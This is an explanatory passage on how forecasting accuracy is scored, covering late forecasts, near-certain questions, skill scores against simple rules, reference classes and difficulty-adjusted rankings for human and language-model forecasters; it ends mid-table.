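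### Scoring forecasts late

A question can be uncertain when it opens and near-certain by the time it closes. Tournaments usually deal with this by averaging scores over days. In the version that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, a forecaster's score on a question is the average of their daily Brier scores.

Suppose a question is open for 100 days. The forecasters say 30% for the first 80 days, then an announcement all but rules the event out and they say 2% for the last 20. If the event doesn't happen, their average Brier score is 0.072, compared with 0.09 for the 80 days when the outcome was uncertain. A person who joins after the announcement and says 2% scores 0.0004.

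Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, object that such averages ignore when people made their forecasts. In their example, two people both give 75% to an event that happens, one of them a day earlier than the other. They get identical Brier scores, although the second had an extra day of news. Schuler and colleagues propose giving people the worst possible score for every day without a forecast, so that waiting would worsen their scores.

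Averaging over days can also reward dishonest forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the rule behind Good Judgment Open wasn't proper, and that forecasters could sometimes expect a better score from a probability much higher than the one they believed. For example, an event might have a 10% chance of happening on the first day and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance on the second, with the question closing as soon as it happens. The honest forecast on the first morning is 19%. But if the event happens that day, the first forecast determines the whole score, and otherwise it counts for only half, so a forecast of 26% has the best expected score.

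Comparisons between forecasters also depend on when their forecasts are scored. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021), a paper from the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compares superforecasters with users of Good Judgment Open. The users' average error just before a question resolved was about the same as the superforecasters' error 30 days before resolution. Scoring the two groups at those different times would hide the superforecasters' advantage.

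The paper also reports that the users' error at 30 days was larger than the superforecasters' error at any point up to 300 days out. This is harder to interpret, because only questions that stayed open for 300 days can contribute to the 300-day figure, and these may differ from the rest. On PredictionBook, a site where users write and resolve their own questions, forecasts made more than five years ahead scored better (0.140) than those made less than a year ahead (0.162). The long-range forecasts were also more extreme, which suggests people were asking about less likely events. Any given question gets easier as time passes, but differences between questions can have a larger effect on scores.

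A New York Times analysis of the 2026 US midterm elections, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the race, prediction markets did no better than forecasts built from polls and other indicators. The markets did better only as Election Day neared and the polls became outdated. A record made from final prices would therefore cover only the period in which the markets were ahead.

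### What the headline figures count

| Record | Published figure | Treatment of near-settled questions | Figure under another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | 35–72% better than rival research teams | Daily averages include the last days | A comparison, so easy questions tend to shrink it |
| Metaculus' track-record page | Brier score of 0.092 at resolution | Included | 0.126 averaged over the time questions were open |
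| Polymarket, McCullough's dashboard | Nearly 90% correct | Removed only if the outcome was already known | About 73% for prices between 10% and 90% |
| Kalshi's own study | Brier score of 0.02 just before closing | No exclusion reported | About 0.09 three months earlier |

Good Judgment mostly reports its accuracy relative to others. According to a copy of its track-record page in Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*, superforecasters beat every competing research team in the IARPA tournament by 35–72%, and Good Judgment was over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with classified information. AI Impacts concludes that such percentages are reductions in Brier score. Near-certain questions can shrink these percentages, even though they make an average score look better. In the earlier example of a skilled and a clueless forecaster, the skilled one's score is 36% lower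 on hard questions alone but only 27% lower when 80% of the questions are easy.

Metaculus lets readers choose when to evaluate its community prediction. In 2023 the default was the moment of resolution, which gave a Brier score of 0.092 for questions resolved up to mid-March of that year. Choosing "all times" gave 0.126 for the same questions. The second score is closer to what a person should expect from a forecast they look up at a random time while a question is open. The record contained very little about long-range forecasts, since only eight questions had been open long enough to be scored five years before they resolved.

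Polymarket's best-known accuracy figure is the percentage of correct predictions on a dashboard by the data scientist Alex McCullough, which CoinDesk (2025) reported as nearly 90%. McCullough removed markets above 90% or below 10% if their outcomes were already known but they had not formally settled. This correction is sensible, but it keeps the markets on all the candidates with no real chance of winning, because nobody knows for certain that they have lost until the result.

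The unsigned Polymarket analysis goes further and counts only prices between 10% and 90%. Weighting its results by number of contracts gives 72% correct for yes-or-no questions and 74% for questions with several answers. Sports was the hardest category of yes-or-no question, at 68%. Even perfectly calibrated prices with the same spread as the yes-or-no contracts would have been right only about 71% of the time, so these results don't show that the prices were bad. Accuracy drops from about 90% to about 73% because the analysis removes questions that almost anybody would have gotten right.

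Brier scores for prediction markets vary just as much with the choice of markets. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) quotes a score of 0.0159 for Polymarket markets with over $1 million in trading, measured a day before resolution, and compares Polymarket's scores with the 0.18 to 0.22 typical of sports betting lines. A perfect forecaster would expect to score 0.0159 on events with a 1.6% chance of happening, whereas many sports matches are close to even. The same markets have a worse score, 0.0256, twelve hours before resolution. Prices normally become more accurate as resolution approaches, so the two figures may not cover quite the same contracts. Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, which follows elections on Polymarket and Kalshi, gives a combined score of 0.08 one day before the vote.

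Kalshi's figures come from a company study of 2.3 million bets, which Hoffman (2026) reported in August in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*. The score was 0.02 just before markets closed, for example on the day of an election, and about 0.09 three months earlier. Superforecasters scored 0.083 on ForecastBench, but on the 57 relatively hard questions mentioned above. Kalshi's markets are very different, so we can't tell from these scores who is more accurate, although the article describes Kalshi as on par with superforecasters.

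*Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (Axios, 2026) describes a study in which Kalshi also has a "perfect forecast record" on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The study used prices from the day before each meeting, when most of the relevant information is public. Fortune (2026) reports that the rival forecasters were wrong only once in the period, so their record differs from Kalshi's by one meeting. Counting right answers also hides differences that matter to traders. Before the July 2026 meeting, the futures market gave about a two-thirds chance that rates would stay the same, and Kalshi's price was up to ten points higher. Rates stayed the same, so both count as right, but their Brier scores would be about 0.11 for the futures market and 0.05 for Kalshi.

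Calibration results are less affected by this problem, because they compare forecasts with outcomes separately at each probability. A large number of near-zero prices can't make the 40% forecasts look better, but it can dominate any single number that averages over all the forecasts. The largest calibration study covers about one million questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, and Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, reports that the forecasts were well calibrated overall. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that well-calibrated prices may contain no information.

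A platform can make its average easier to interpret by publishing a reference score beside it. Hypermind, a smaller prediction market, does something like this. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports a skill score of 45.6% over 1,141 markets, meaning that the error of Hypermind's prices was a little over half that of a forecaster relying on chance.

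### Reasons to keep near-certain questions

Removing every near-certain question from a record would be a mistake, because people often ask forecasters about things that probably won't happen. Sempere and Lawsen's examples of how people have used forecasting platforms include the probability of nuclear war and of a global catastrophe. If half the questions someone asks have predictable answers, an average that includes such questions fairly describes the errors they will encounter. A score based only on contested questions would understate how reliable the forecaster will be for that person.

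Near-certain forecasts can also contain significant errors. On Kalshi, people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, so the events happened less than half as often as the prices implied. An evaluator who kept only prices between 10 and 90 cents would miss this error. For anyone using those prices to judge a small risk, it matters more than the platform's accuracy on close elections.

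Worse, filtering by the forecaster's own probability hides overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster gives 97% to 20 events and only 14 of them happen. The Brier score on these events is 0.28, worse than always saying 50%, yet a filter that keeps only forecasts between 10% and 90% would remove all of them. The evaluator needs another source, such as a market or a second group of forecasters, to decide which questions were nearly settled.

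The evaluator also has to apply the filter at the time of each forecast. A question that stood at 40% in June and 1% in September was still uncertain in June, and dropping it because of its September probability would discard the forecasts that were hardest to make. The evaluator doesn't have to drop any questions if the record gives separate scores for those with reference probabilities below 5%, between 5% and 95%, and above 95%. A reader who wants advice on a disputed election can then look at the middle group.

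## How well would a simple rule have done on the same questions?

An evaluator can find out how much of a good score comes from easy questions by scoring a simple rule on the same ones. The rule might be to say 50% every time, or to answer No to everything. The skill score expresses the comparison as a single number:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score).

The reference is whatever rule or rival forecaster the evaluator chooses. A skill score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the reference, 1 means perfect foresight, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse than the reference.

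The skilled forecaster in the earlier example scored 0.048 on a set in which 80% of the questions were easy. The clueless forecaster, who in effect gave the base rate of each question type, scored 0.066. The skill score is 1 − 0.048/0.066, or about 0.27, so the skilled forecaster removed 27% of the error left by that simple rule. Other rules make the same record look much better:

| Simple rule | Rule's Brier score | Skill score of the 0.048 record |
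|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Always No (0%) | 0.116 | 0.59 |
| Overall base rate (11.6%) | 0.103 | 0.53 |
| Base rate of each question type | 0.066 | 0.27 |

A company that wanted to impress its clients would publish the 0.81 figure. Only the last row excludes credit for telling easy questions from hard ones.

If the reference forecast is always the overall base rate, its Brier score equals the uncertainty term in the earlier decomposition, so the skill score is (resolution − reliability) ÷ uncertainty. But a skill score still depends on the mix of questions. If the reference forecast is instead the base rate for each question type, the same forecaster's skill score falls from 0.27 to 0.14 when the share of easy questions rises from 80% to 95%.

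### What each rule requires

Saying 50% every time requires no knowledge, and it is hard to beat only when outcomes are close to even. Professional sport comes close to this because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* estimates that skilled forecasters beat this rule by 0.04 Brier points in sport and by 0.13 on Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, and concludes that the Metaculus forecasters removed about three times as much uncertainty. But about 30% of Metaculus' yes-or-no questions resolve Yes, and if that held for these questions, saying 30% every time would have gained 0.04 of the 0.13 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

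Always answering No requires knowing only that people tend to ask about changes and dramatic events, so Yes is usually the surprising answer. Gilbert used this rule against Finley's tornado forecasts. Its Brier score equals b, the share of questions that resolve Yes, so it beats a constant forecast of 50% whenever b is below 25%. A constant forecast of b scores b(1 − b), which is better by b². That difference is large when b is 30% (0.30 against 0.21) and tiny when b is 2% (0.02 against 0.0196). Under the log score, always answering No is a terrible rule, because a single Yes brings an infinite penalty.

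To use the base rate of each question type as a forecast, someone has to sort the questions into types and find out how often similar events happened before. These base rates predict well when there are many past cases and the causes haven't changed. As a shortcut, evaluators often calculate them from the outcomes of the questions they are scoring. No forecaster could have known those frequencies in advance, so a forecaster who loses narrowly to such a rule may still have beaten any rule available at the time.

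The base rate also has to match the length of the forecast. If an event has the same chance f each year, independent of other years, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1% annual chance becomes about 63% over a century.

Forecasters call the rule "things stay as they are" persistence, and using it requires only knowing the current state. It works well for things that change little over the forecast period, such as national borders, and badly for things that follow a cycle, such as temperature, where July's value is a poor forecast for January. It is also no use for predicting whether a share price will be higher next month, because "the same as today" is exactly on the boundary between Yes and No. Trend extrapolation requires a series of past values and assumes that the recent direction will continue.

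Extrapolation can leave little room for improvement. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2010 study, coauthored by Daniel Reeves, that compared prediction markets with simple models. The model for American football used home advantage and each team's win-loss record. The model for films' box office receipts used the number of screens and the volume of Google searches. The markets' errors were only 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films. Reeves and his coauthors suspected that closely matched teams might explain the football result, so they looked separately at games between winning and losing teams. The market's error was still only slightly smaller, at 13.0 points compared with 13.5 for the win-loss model.

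Astral Codex Ten objects that these percentages make the markets look worse than they were. Adding win-loss records to a model that used only home advantage reduced the error by 0.8, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as knowing how good the two teams were. Both descriptions are accurate, but the percentages compare the market's improvement with the total error, while Astral Codex Ten compares it with the improvement from adding win-loss records.

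### Experts against simple rules

The best-known comparison of experts with simple rules is in Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that about 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts made some 28,000 predictions. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). The simplest rule, which Tetlock called a dart-throwing chimpanzee, gave each of the three outcomes a one-third chance.

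The average expert beat chance only slightly and did slightly worse than rules that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many ideas and expressed more doubt ("foxes") sometimes beat those rules by a small margin, while those who applied one big idea everywhere ("hedgehogs") did worse than chance. Formal statistical models beat everyone, and Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, identifies the best of these models as autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own recent values and those of related quantities.

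The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps", where the chimps stand for random guessing. Tetlock had deliberately left out what he called dumb questions, which experts would have got right and random guesses would often have got wrong. He had also divided the possible answers into sensible ranges. Random guesses spread over growth of −50%, 2% and 50% would have done much worse. Caplan is right that this choice of questions narrowed the gap between experts and random guessing. But his objection is much weaker against the comparison with extrapolation, because a rule that predicts more of the same also gets the dumb questions right.

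In a later study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues gave experts a better chance by choosing slow-moving subjects on which they thought knowledge might help. They scored forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecasts could not be scored until 2022. The study compared the forecasters with a rule that always predicted no change and a rule that always gave the true frequency of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

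| Brier score | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

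Over 25 years, proliferation experts had a skill score of about 0.5 against the base rate, and non-experts about 0.2. The experts gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't. On questions about borders, both groups beat the base rate, but experts did no better than non-experts.

These results show that people can beat simple rules over long periods, though the evidence is thin. All the nuclear successes come from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. The results also don't overturn the 2005 findings, which covered changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators. Tetlock said at a 2015 Edge class that people who beat random guessing on five-year questions in his earlier tournaments still did no better than simple extrapolation.

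### Language models against simple rules

Language-model forecasters from late 2025 clearly beat a single base rate applied to every question. FutureSearch's *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* used AI agents to write 1,499 questions from news articles and company forecasts. About 29% resolved Yes. The Metaculus figure of roughly 30% was already available, so a forecaster could have chosen a similar base rate without knowing the outcomes.

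| Forecaster | Brier score | Error removed, compared with always 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Always No | 0.292 | −41% |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | −21% |
| Always 30% | 0.207 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 35% |

A better rule would have separated the questions by type, such as court rulings and hurricanes, and the models' advantage over it would probably have been smaller.

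ForecastBench's own naive forecaster is weak on dataset questions. If a system leaves such a question blank, ForecastBench fills in 50% (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). In the first comparison with humans, superforecasters scored 0.118 on these questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.138 and the median member of the public 0.153. Even the median member of the public had a skill score of 0.39 relative to always answering 50%.

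Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that dataset questions have plenty of history and clear base rates, so 50% is much too low a bar. (Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison.) In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) set a higher one with a rule that uses no language model. On dataset questions, the rule gives the base rate for each data source and kind of question, and on market questions it copies the market price.

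Murphy reports his results on the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50. On 200 dataset questions from October and November 2025, the base-rate rule scored 58.3, or a Brier score of 0.174. If the rule had done equally well on the 2024 questions, the public's skill score would fall from 0.39 to 0.12 and the superforecasters' from 0.53 to 0.32.

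Murphy compared the rule with his own system (BLF) and three others near the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard in April 2026. Grok and Foresight each had forecasts for only one of the two rounds of questions, so the rule's score differs between rows.

| System | Brier Index, dataset questions | Base-rate rule, same questions | Implied skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLF | 62.7 | 58.3 | 0.20 |
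| Grok 4.20 | 61.4 | 56.7 | 0.21 |
| Cassi | 59.6 | 58.3 | 0.06 |
| Foresight-32B | 57.6 | 59.9 | −0.12 |

The leads of BLF and Grok are too large to attribute to luck, but the differences for Cassi and Foresight could be due to luck. When Murphy combined dataset and market questions, only BLF beat the rule by a statistically significant margin. The other three, all leading systems of early 2026 with search tools, had not clearly proved better overall than a lookup table and a market price. The tests used past questions, and stronger models have come out since.

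### Which base rate?

Every base rate comes from a group of similar cases, called a reference class. Forecasters call relying on base rates the outside view. Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* quotes the psychologists Kahneman and Lovallo, who contrasted it with the inside view, in which people reason from the details of the case at hand. The outside view is less objective than it sounds, because most events belong to many reference classes and somebody has to choose one.

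Tetlock and colleagues had to decide which countries to include. Of their 42 questions about plausible nuclear powers, 5 resolved yes within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. If they had asked about all of the world's roughly 200 states in both years, the same 5 events would have produced a base rate of between 1% and 2%. Adding easy cases such as Iceland and Fiji would have improved everyone's average score, even though no one would have known more about harder cases such as Pakistan.

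One of Murphy's examples shows a language model switching reference classes mid-forecast. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. The model's first estimate was 5%, based on a finding that attempts to rename places succeed less than 1% of the time. Information that Google Maps had already adopted the new name raised the estimate to 65%. The model's final forecast was 28%, on the grounds that WorldAtlas used fixed map images, which such sites take one to three years to update. Four other runs did not account for the fixed images, and the average of all five was 57%. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time.

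Historical base rates can also mislead when conditions have changed. FutureSearch found that language-model agents often extrapolate these rates without checking whether the process that produced them is still active.

The choice is hardest when the event has never happened. One common method, Laplace's rule, adds one to the number of past events and two to the number of past cases before dividing. The textbook chapter *Base Rates and Reference Classes* notes that this would have given the first US president a 50% chance of resigning, which seems far too high. It suggests basing the starting estimate on a broader class of cases instead, and cites Tom Davidson's report on AI development as a good example.

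For AI, the broader classes give very different probabilities. Suppose someone wants the probability that advanced AI will cause a global catastrophe. They could class AI with new technologies, which rarely cause catastrophe. If they list 100 major technologies and count no global catastrophes, Laplace's rule gives 1/102, or about 1%. Or they could class AI with more capable species, which tend to displace others. If they list five encounters between a more capable species and another and count four displacements, the same rule gives 5/7, or about 71%. These counts are invented, but any reasonable counts would leave a wide gap.

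Each reference class leaves out something important. People design and sell AI and can regulate it, as with earlier technologies, but a steam engine can't make plans. A highly capable AI might resemble a new species that can outthink humans, but evolution hasn't shaped it to compete for food and territory, and its developers can try to give it other goals. For questions that come up often, an evaluator can check which reference class has produced better scores. Nobody can do that here, so the choice depends on arguments about which similarities matter.

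### When the reference has almost no error

The choice of reference class can greatly change a skill score. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance by some date, and it doesn't happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.01, which gives a skill score of 0.98 against a rule that assigned a 71% chance and −99 against a rule that assigned 1%.

The second number is so extreme because the skill score divides by the reference's error, which is only 0.0001. When events are rare, averaging over many questions helps less than one might expect. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening. The reference rule correctly assigns 1% to each, and a slightly worse forecaster assigns 2%.

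| Events that happen | Chance of this result | Rule's Brier score | Forecaster's Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | −3 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.0197 | 0.0196 | 0.005 |

The forecasts are the same in every row. With no events, the forecaster's error looks four times as large as the rule's, but the difference is only 0.0003. With two events, the forecaster scores slightly better than the rule.

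The five-year nuclear forecasts have this problem. Only one of the 42 events happened in that time, Pakistan's 1998 weapons test, so the base-rate rule scored about 0.023. The non-experts' published score of 0.03 is rounded, so the exact figure could be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.035. Their skill score could therefore be anywhere from −0.08 to −0.5, and the experts' from −0.08 to 0.35. If Pakistan had tested its weapons after the five years ended, both rules would have scored exactly zero and the skill score would have been undefined.

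An evaluator can limit this distortion by averaging the errors across questions before dividing, rather than averaging a separate skill score for each question. The evaluator can also publish both Brier scores and the number of events next to the skill score. A reader who sees a skill score of −3 alongside Brier scores of 0.0004 and 0.0001 and "no events" will know not to give it much weight.

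## Can scores be adjusted for the difficulty of the questions?

Evaluators can adjust scores for difficulty, which removes much, but not all, of the advantage of answering easy questions. They usually estimate how hard each question was from how well other forecasters did on it. They then give less credit for a good score on an easy question and a smaller penalty for a bad score on a hard one.

Adjusting for difficulty matters because scores often vary much more between questions than between forecasters. Murphy ran 12 configurations of language-model forecasting systems on the same 400 ForecastBench questions, five times each. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between configurations for less than 3%. The rest came from variation between runs and from some configurations doing better on particular questions. Differences between configurations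 would have accounted for a larger share if some of them had been much weaker forecasters.

Murphy's comparison of his own system with Grok 4.20 shows how this can affect a ranking. His system scored 73.3 on the Brier Index over two rounds of questions, while Grok, which entered only the first round, scored 70.5. On the first round alone, Murphy's system scored 71.9, so half of its apparent 2.8-point lead came from the second round. Murphy could not distinguish the other 1.4 points from luck.

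The safest way to compare two forecasters is to score them only on the questions both answered. The other methods are for cases where they have too few questions in common, or none.

### Scores relative to other people

A relative score compares a forecaster with others who answered the same question. The simplest version subtracts a reference forecaster's Brier score from the forecaster's own. Let p be the true probability, q the forecaster's probability and m the reference's. The expected difference is

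[p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] − [p(1 − p) + (m − p)²] = (q − p)² − (m − p)².

Subtracting one forecaster's score from another's cancels the unavoidable error p(1 − p), where p is the event's true probability. This error is what makes near-certain questions look easy. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) calls it "irreducible randomness" and notes that it is the same for all contestants. The difference in scores then reflects, on average, how much closer one forecaster was to the truth than the other. For example, suppose an event has a 20% chance, the crowd says 10% and one forecaster says 20%. The forecaster's score minus the crowd's is −0.17 if the event happens and +0.03 if it doesn't, which averages −0.01 (lower is better).

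A relative score can also correct for when people made their forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the crowd's median at that moment, so somebody who joins after a decisive announcement is compared with a crowd that has heard the same news. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a different method, used in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined human forecasters with software. Evaluators gave each forecaster the median score for every day before their first forecast, so joining late neither helped nor hurt on those days.

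Metaculus' peer score applies the same idea to the log score. In the form that Murphy gives, it is

peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln G),

where p is now the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that everyone else gave to it. If a forecaster said 80% and two others said 50% and 72%, G is 60% and the peer score is about 29. A positive score means the forecaster did better than the others.

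Zong and colleagues subtracted the mean Brier score on each question from each score, then divided by the standard deviation of the scores on that question. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition did this separately for each day. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that many adjustments are possible and that it is hard to justify one over another.

This version works badly for near-certain questions. If three people give 1%, 2% and 3% to an event that doesn't happen, their standardized scores are −1.11, −0.20 and 1.31. If they instead give 20%, 50% and 80%, their scores are almost the same, at −1.09, −0.24 and 1.33. A difference of one percentage point on the near-certain question therefore counts about as much as a difference of 30 points on the uncertain one.

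Standardizing can also reward overconfidence, which plain subtraction doesn't do. If the first event really had a 2% chance, the person who said 2% was right and had an expected score of −0.20, but the person who said 1% had a much better expected score, −1.06. This happens because the three people's scores are closest together when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by their spread exaggerates the small gain from having said 1%.

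Relative scores depend on who else is competing. A forecaster who beats beginners by 0.03 may be worse than one who beats superforecasters by 0.01. Relative scores also can't show how far anyone was from the truth, since all the forecasters can share the same mistake. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) calls it "a deep question" whether a tournament can reveal a contestant's absolute error. One model roughly estimates this error for the best-scoring contestants, but its assumptions are hard to check.

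### When two forecasters share no questions

Suppose Ana answered 50 easy questions and Ben answered 50 hard ones. Their scores can't be compared directly, but a third forecaster, Carla, answered all 100 questions. She scored 0.04 on Ana's questions and 0.20 on Ben's, for an average of 0.12.

| | Brier score | Carla's score on the same questions | Difference | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
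| Ana | 0.06 | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.14 |
| Ben | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.08 |

Ana's unadjusted score is 0.10 better than Ben's, but she did slightly worse than Carla, while Ben did clearly better than Carla. Adding Carla's overall average of 0.12 to each difference puts the results back on the usual scale, where Ben leads by 0.06.

A two-way fixed-effects model extends this calculation to many forecasters with overlapping sets of questions. It assumes that

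score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise.

The forecaster effect measures skill and the question effect measures difficulty. Murphy describes a way to estimate both. The evaluator starts with rough forecaster effects, subtracts them from the scores, and averages what is left on each question to estimate its difficulty. The evaluator then subtracts those difficulties from the scores and averages what is left for each forecaster to update the forecaster effects. Repeating the two steps gives the values that fit the scores best. Only differences between effects matter, so the evaluator must also set a zero point, for example by making the forecaster effects sum to zero.

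The method needs a chain of shared questions between any two forecasters, and each person linking them has to be about as skilled on the questions shared with one neighbor in the chain as on those shared with the other. If Ana's questions were about Carla's own profession, Carla's 0.04 might reflect expertise rather than easy questions, and a typical forecaster might have scored 0.10. Ana would then have beaten the typical forecaster by 0.04, and if Carla was typical on the hard questions, Ana and Ben would have done equally well.

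A fixed-effects model also assumes that a better forecaster leads by the same amount on every question, apart from noise. Near-certain questions violate this assumption because they leave little room for improvement. In the earlier example, the skilled forecaster's adjusted lead over the clueless one is 0.09 on hard questions alone and 0.018 on a set with 80% easy questions. The adjustment removes the advantage that easy questions give to an average score, but the size of the lead still depends on the mix of questions.

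Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, can allow for this. A common version says that the chance of person i answering question j correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))),

where θ is the person's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates able people from less able ones. When a is 2, a person whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance of being right and a person one unit below has a 12% chance. When a is 0.2, the chances are 55% and 45%, so the answer reveals very little about either person. Forecasting versions replace right and wrong answers with measures of how close each probability was to the outcome. A question on which everybody says 2% then has little influence on anyone's estimated ability.

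Merkle and colleagues (2016) adapted such models to geopolitical forecasts, and Bo and colleagues (2017) developed the model mentioned earlier that predicted people's fourth-year scores better than their raw averages did. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied how soon a record becomes informative. Early in a competition, psychological measures of the forecasters helped predict who would do well. As results accumulated, past performance became the stronger predictor, and it was also useful for weighting each person's forecasts in a combined forecast. These models have more quantities to estimate, so they need many forecasts per question, and a forecaster can't easily check the result by hand.

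Another option is to treat forecasting as a series of matches. FutureX, a weekly benchmark for language-model forecasters, uses the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating systems used in chess. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model estimates each system's strength from its head-to-head results over several weeks. In the basic version, the chance that one system beats another is its strength divided by the sum of their strengths. Easy weeks don't inflate anyone's rating, because every match has a loser. But if the model uses only wins and losses, a system could earn a high rating through many narrow wins on near-certain questions.

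### ForecastBench's method

ForecastBench originally ranked everyone by plain Brier score, because its human and machine forecasters had answered the same questions. This stopped working as new models joined and answered new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs the benchmark, replaced the plain score with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the adjusted score allows a fair comparison of any two forecasters, even if they answered completely different questions.

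The adjustment to each forecast is

adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty.

On market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the price was 30%, a forecaster said 20% and the event didn't happen. The forecaster scored 0.04 and the market 0.09, so subtracting the difficulty from the forecaster's score gives −0.05. Adding the average difficulty, which was about 0.077 in August 2026, gives 0.027. This addition puts scores back on the familiar scale, on which someone who says 50% on every question gets 0.25. Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model.

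FRI then averages the adjusted scores separately for market and dataset questions, gives the two averages equal weight, and converts the results to the Brier Index. In the April 2026 leaderboard that Murphy reproduces, superforecasters had an index of 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions. These correspond to adjusted Brier scores of 0.130 and 0.039. The average is 0.085, which gives their overall index of 70.9. (Averaging the two index values directly would have given 72.1.)

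Equal weighting has a large effect on the human score. Dominus points out that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 dataset questions, so each market question affects the overall score about nine times as much as a dataset question.

FRI has a separate "baseline" leaderboard for models without tools or access to market prices, where it uses fixed effects for both kinds of question. It told Dominus that the market price is an appropriate reference for the main leaderboard because entrants can use search tools and other software. In its published reasoning, FRI argues that a forecaster should rank above the market only by beating it.

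A market's error on a question doesn't change after the question resolves, but fixed effects depend on everyone's forecasts, so they change whenever new data arrive. Dominus compared the difficulties published on five consecutive days in August and found that all 2,987 market-question values had changed on the baseline leaderboard, but none had on the main leaderboard.

The market's price is a hard reference to match because the price that forecasters see in their prompts is normally ten days older than the one used for scoring. Where Dominus could compare the two, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A model that copied the price in its prompt would therefore have an adjusted score about 0.008 worse than the market's.

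Adjusting for difficulty doesn't show whether a forecaster knows anything that the market price doesn't already reflect. If all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's score changes each forecaster's score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. *Beyond Brier* found in ForecastBench data that scoring forecasters relative to the market still ranked them by how close they were to a public price, not by what they contributed. A high adjusted score also doesn't guarantee calibration. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which introduces another benchmark that uses the Brier Index, warns that a forecaster can score well by separating likely from unlikely events while being overconfident.

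### Does the adjustment work?

Nobody knows the true ranking of real forecasters, so FRI tested its method on simulated ones. Dominus reports the results from *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*, a technical report by Kučinskas, Bastani and Karger. FRI compared each method's ranking with the true one using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

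| Scoring method | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
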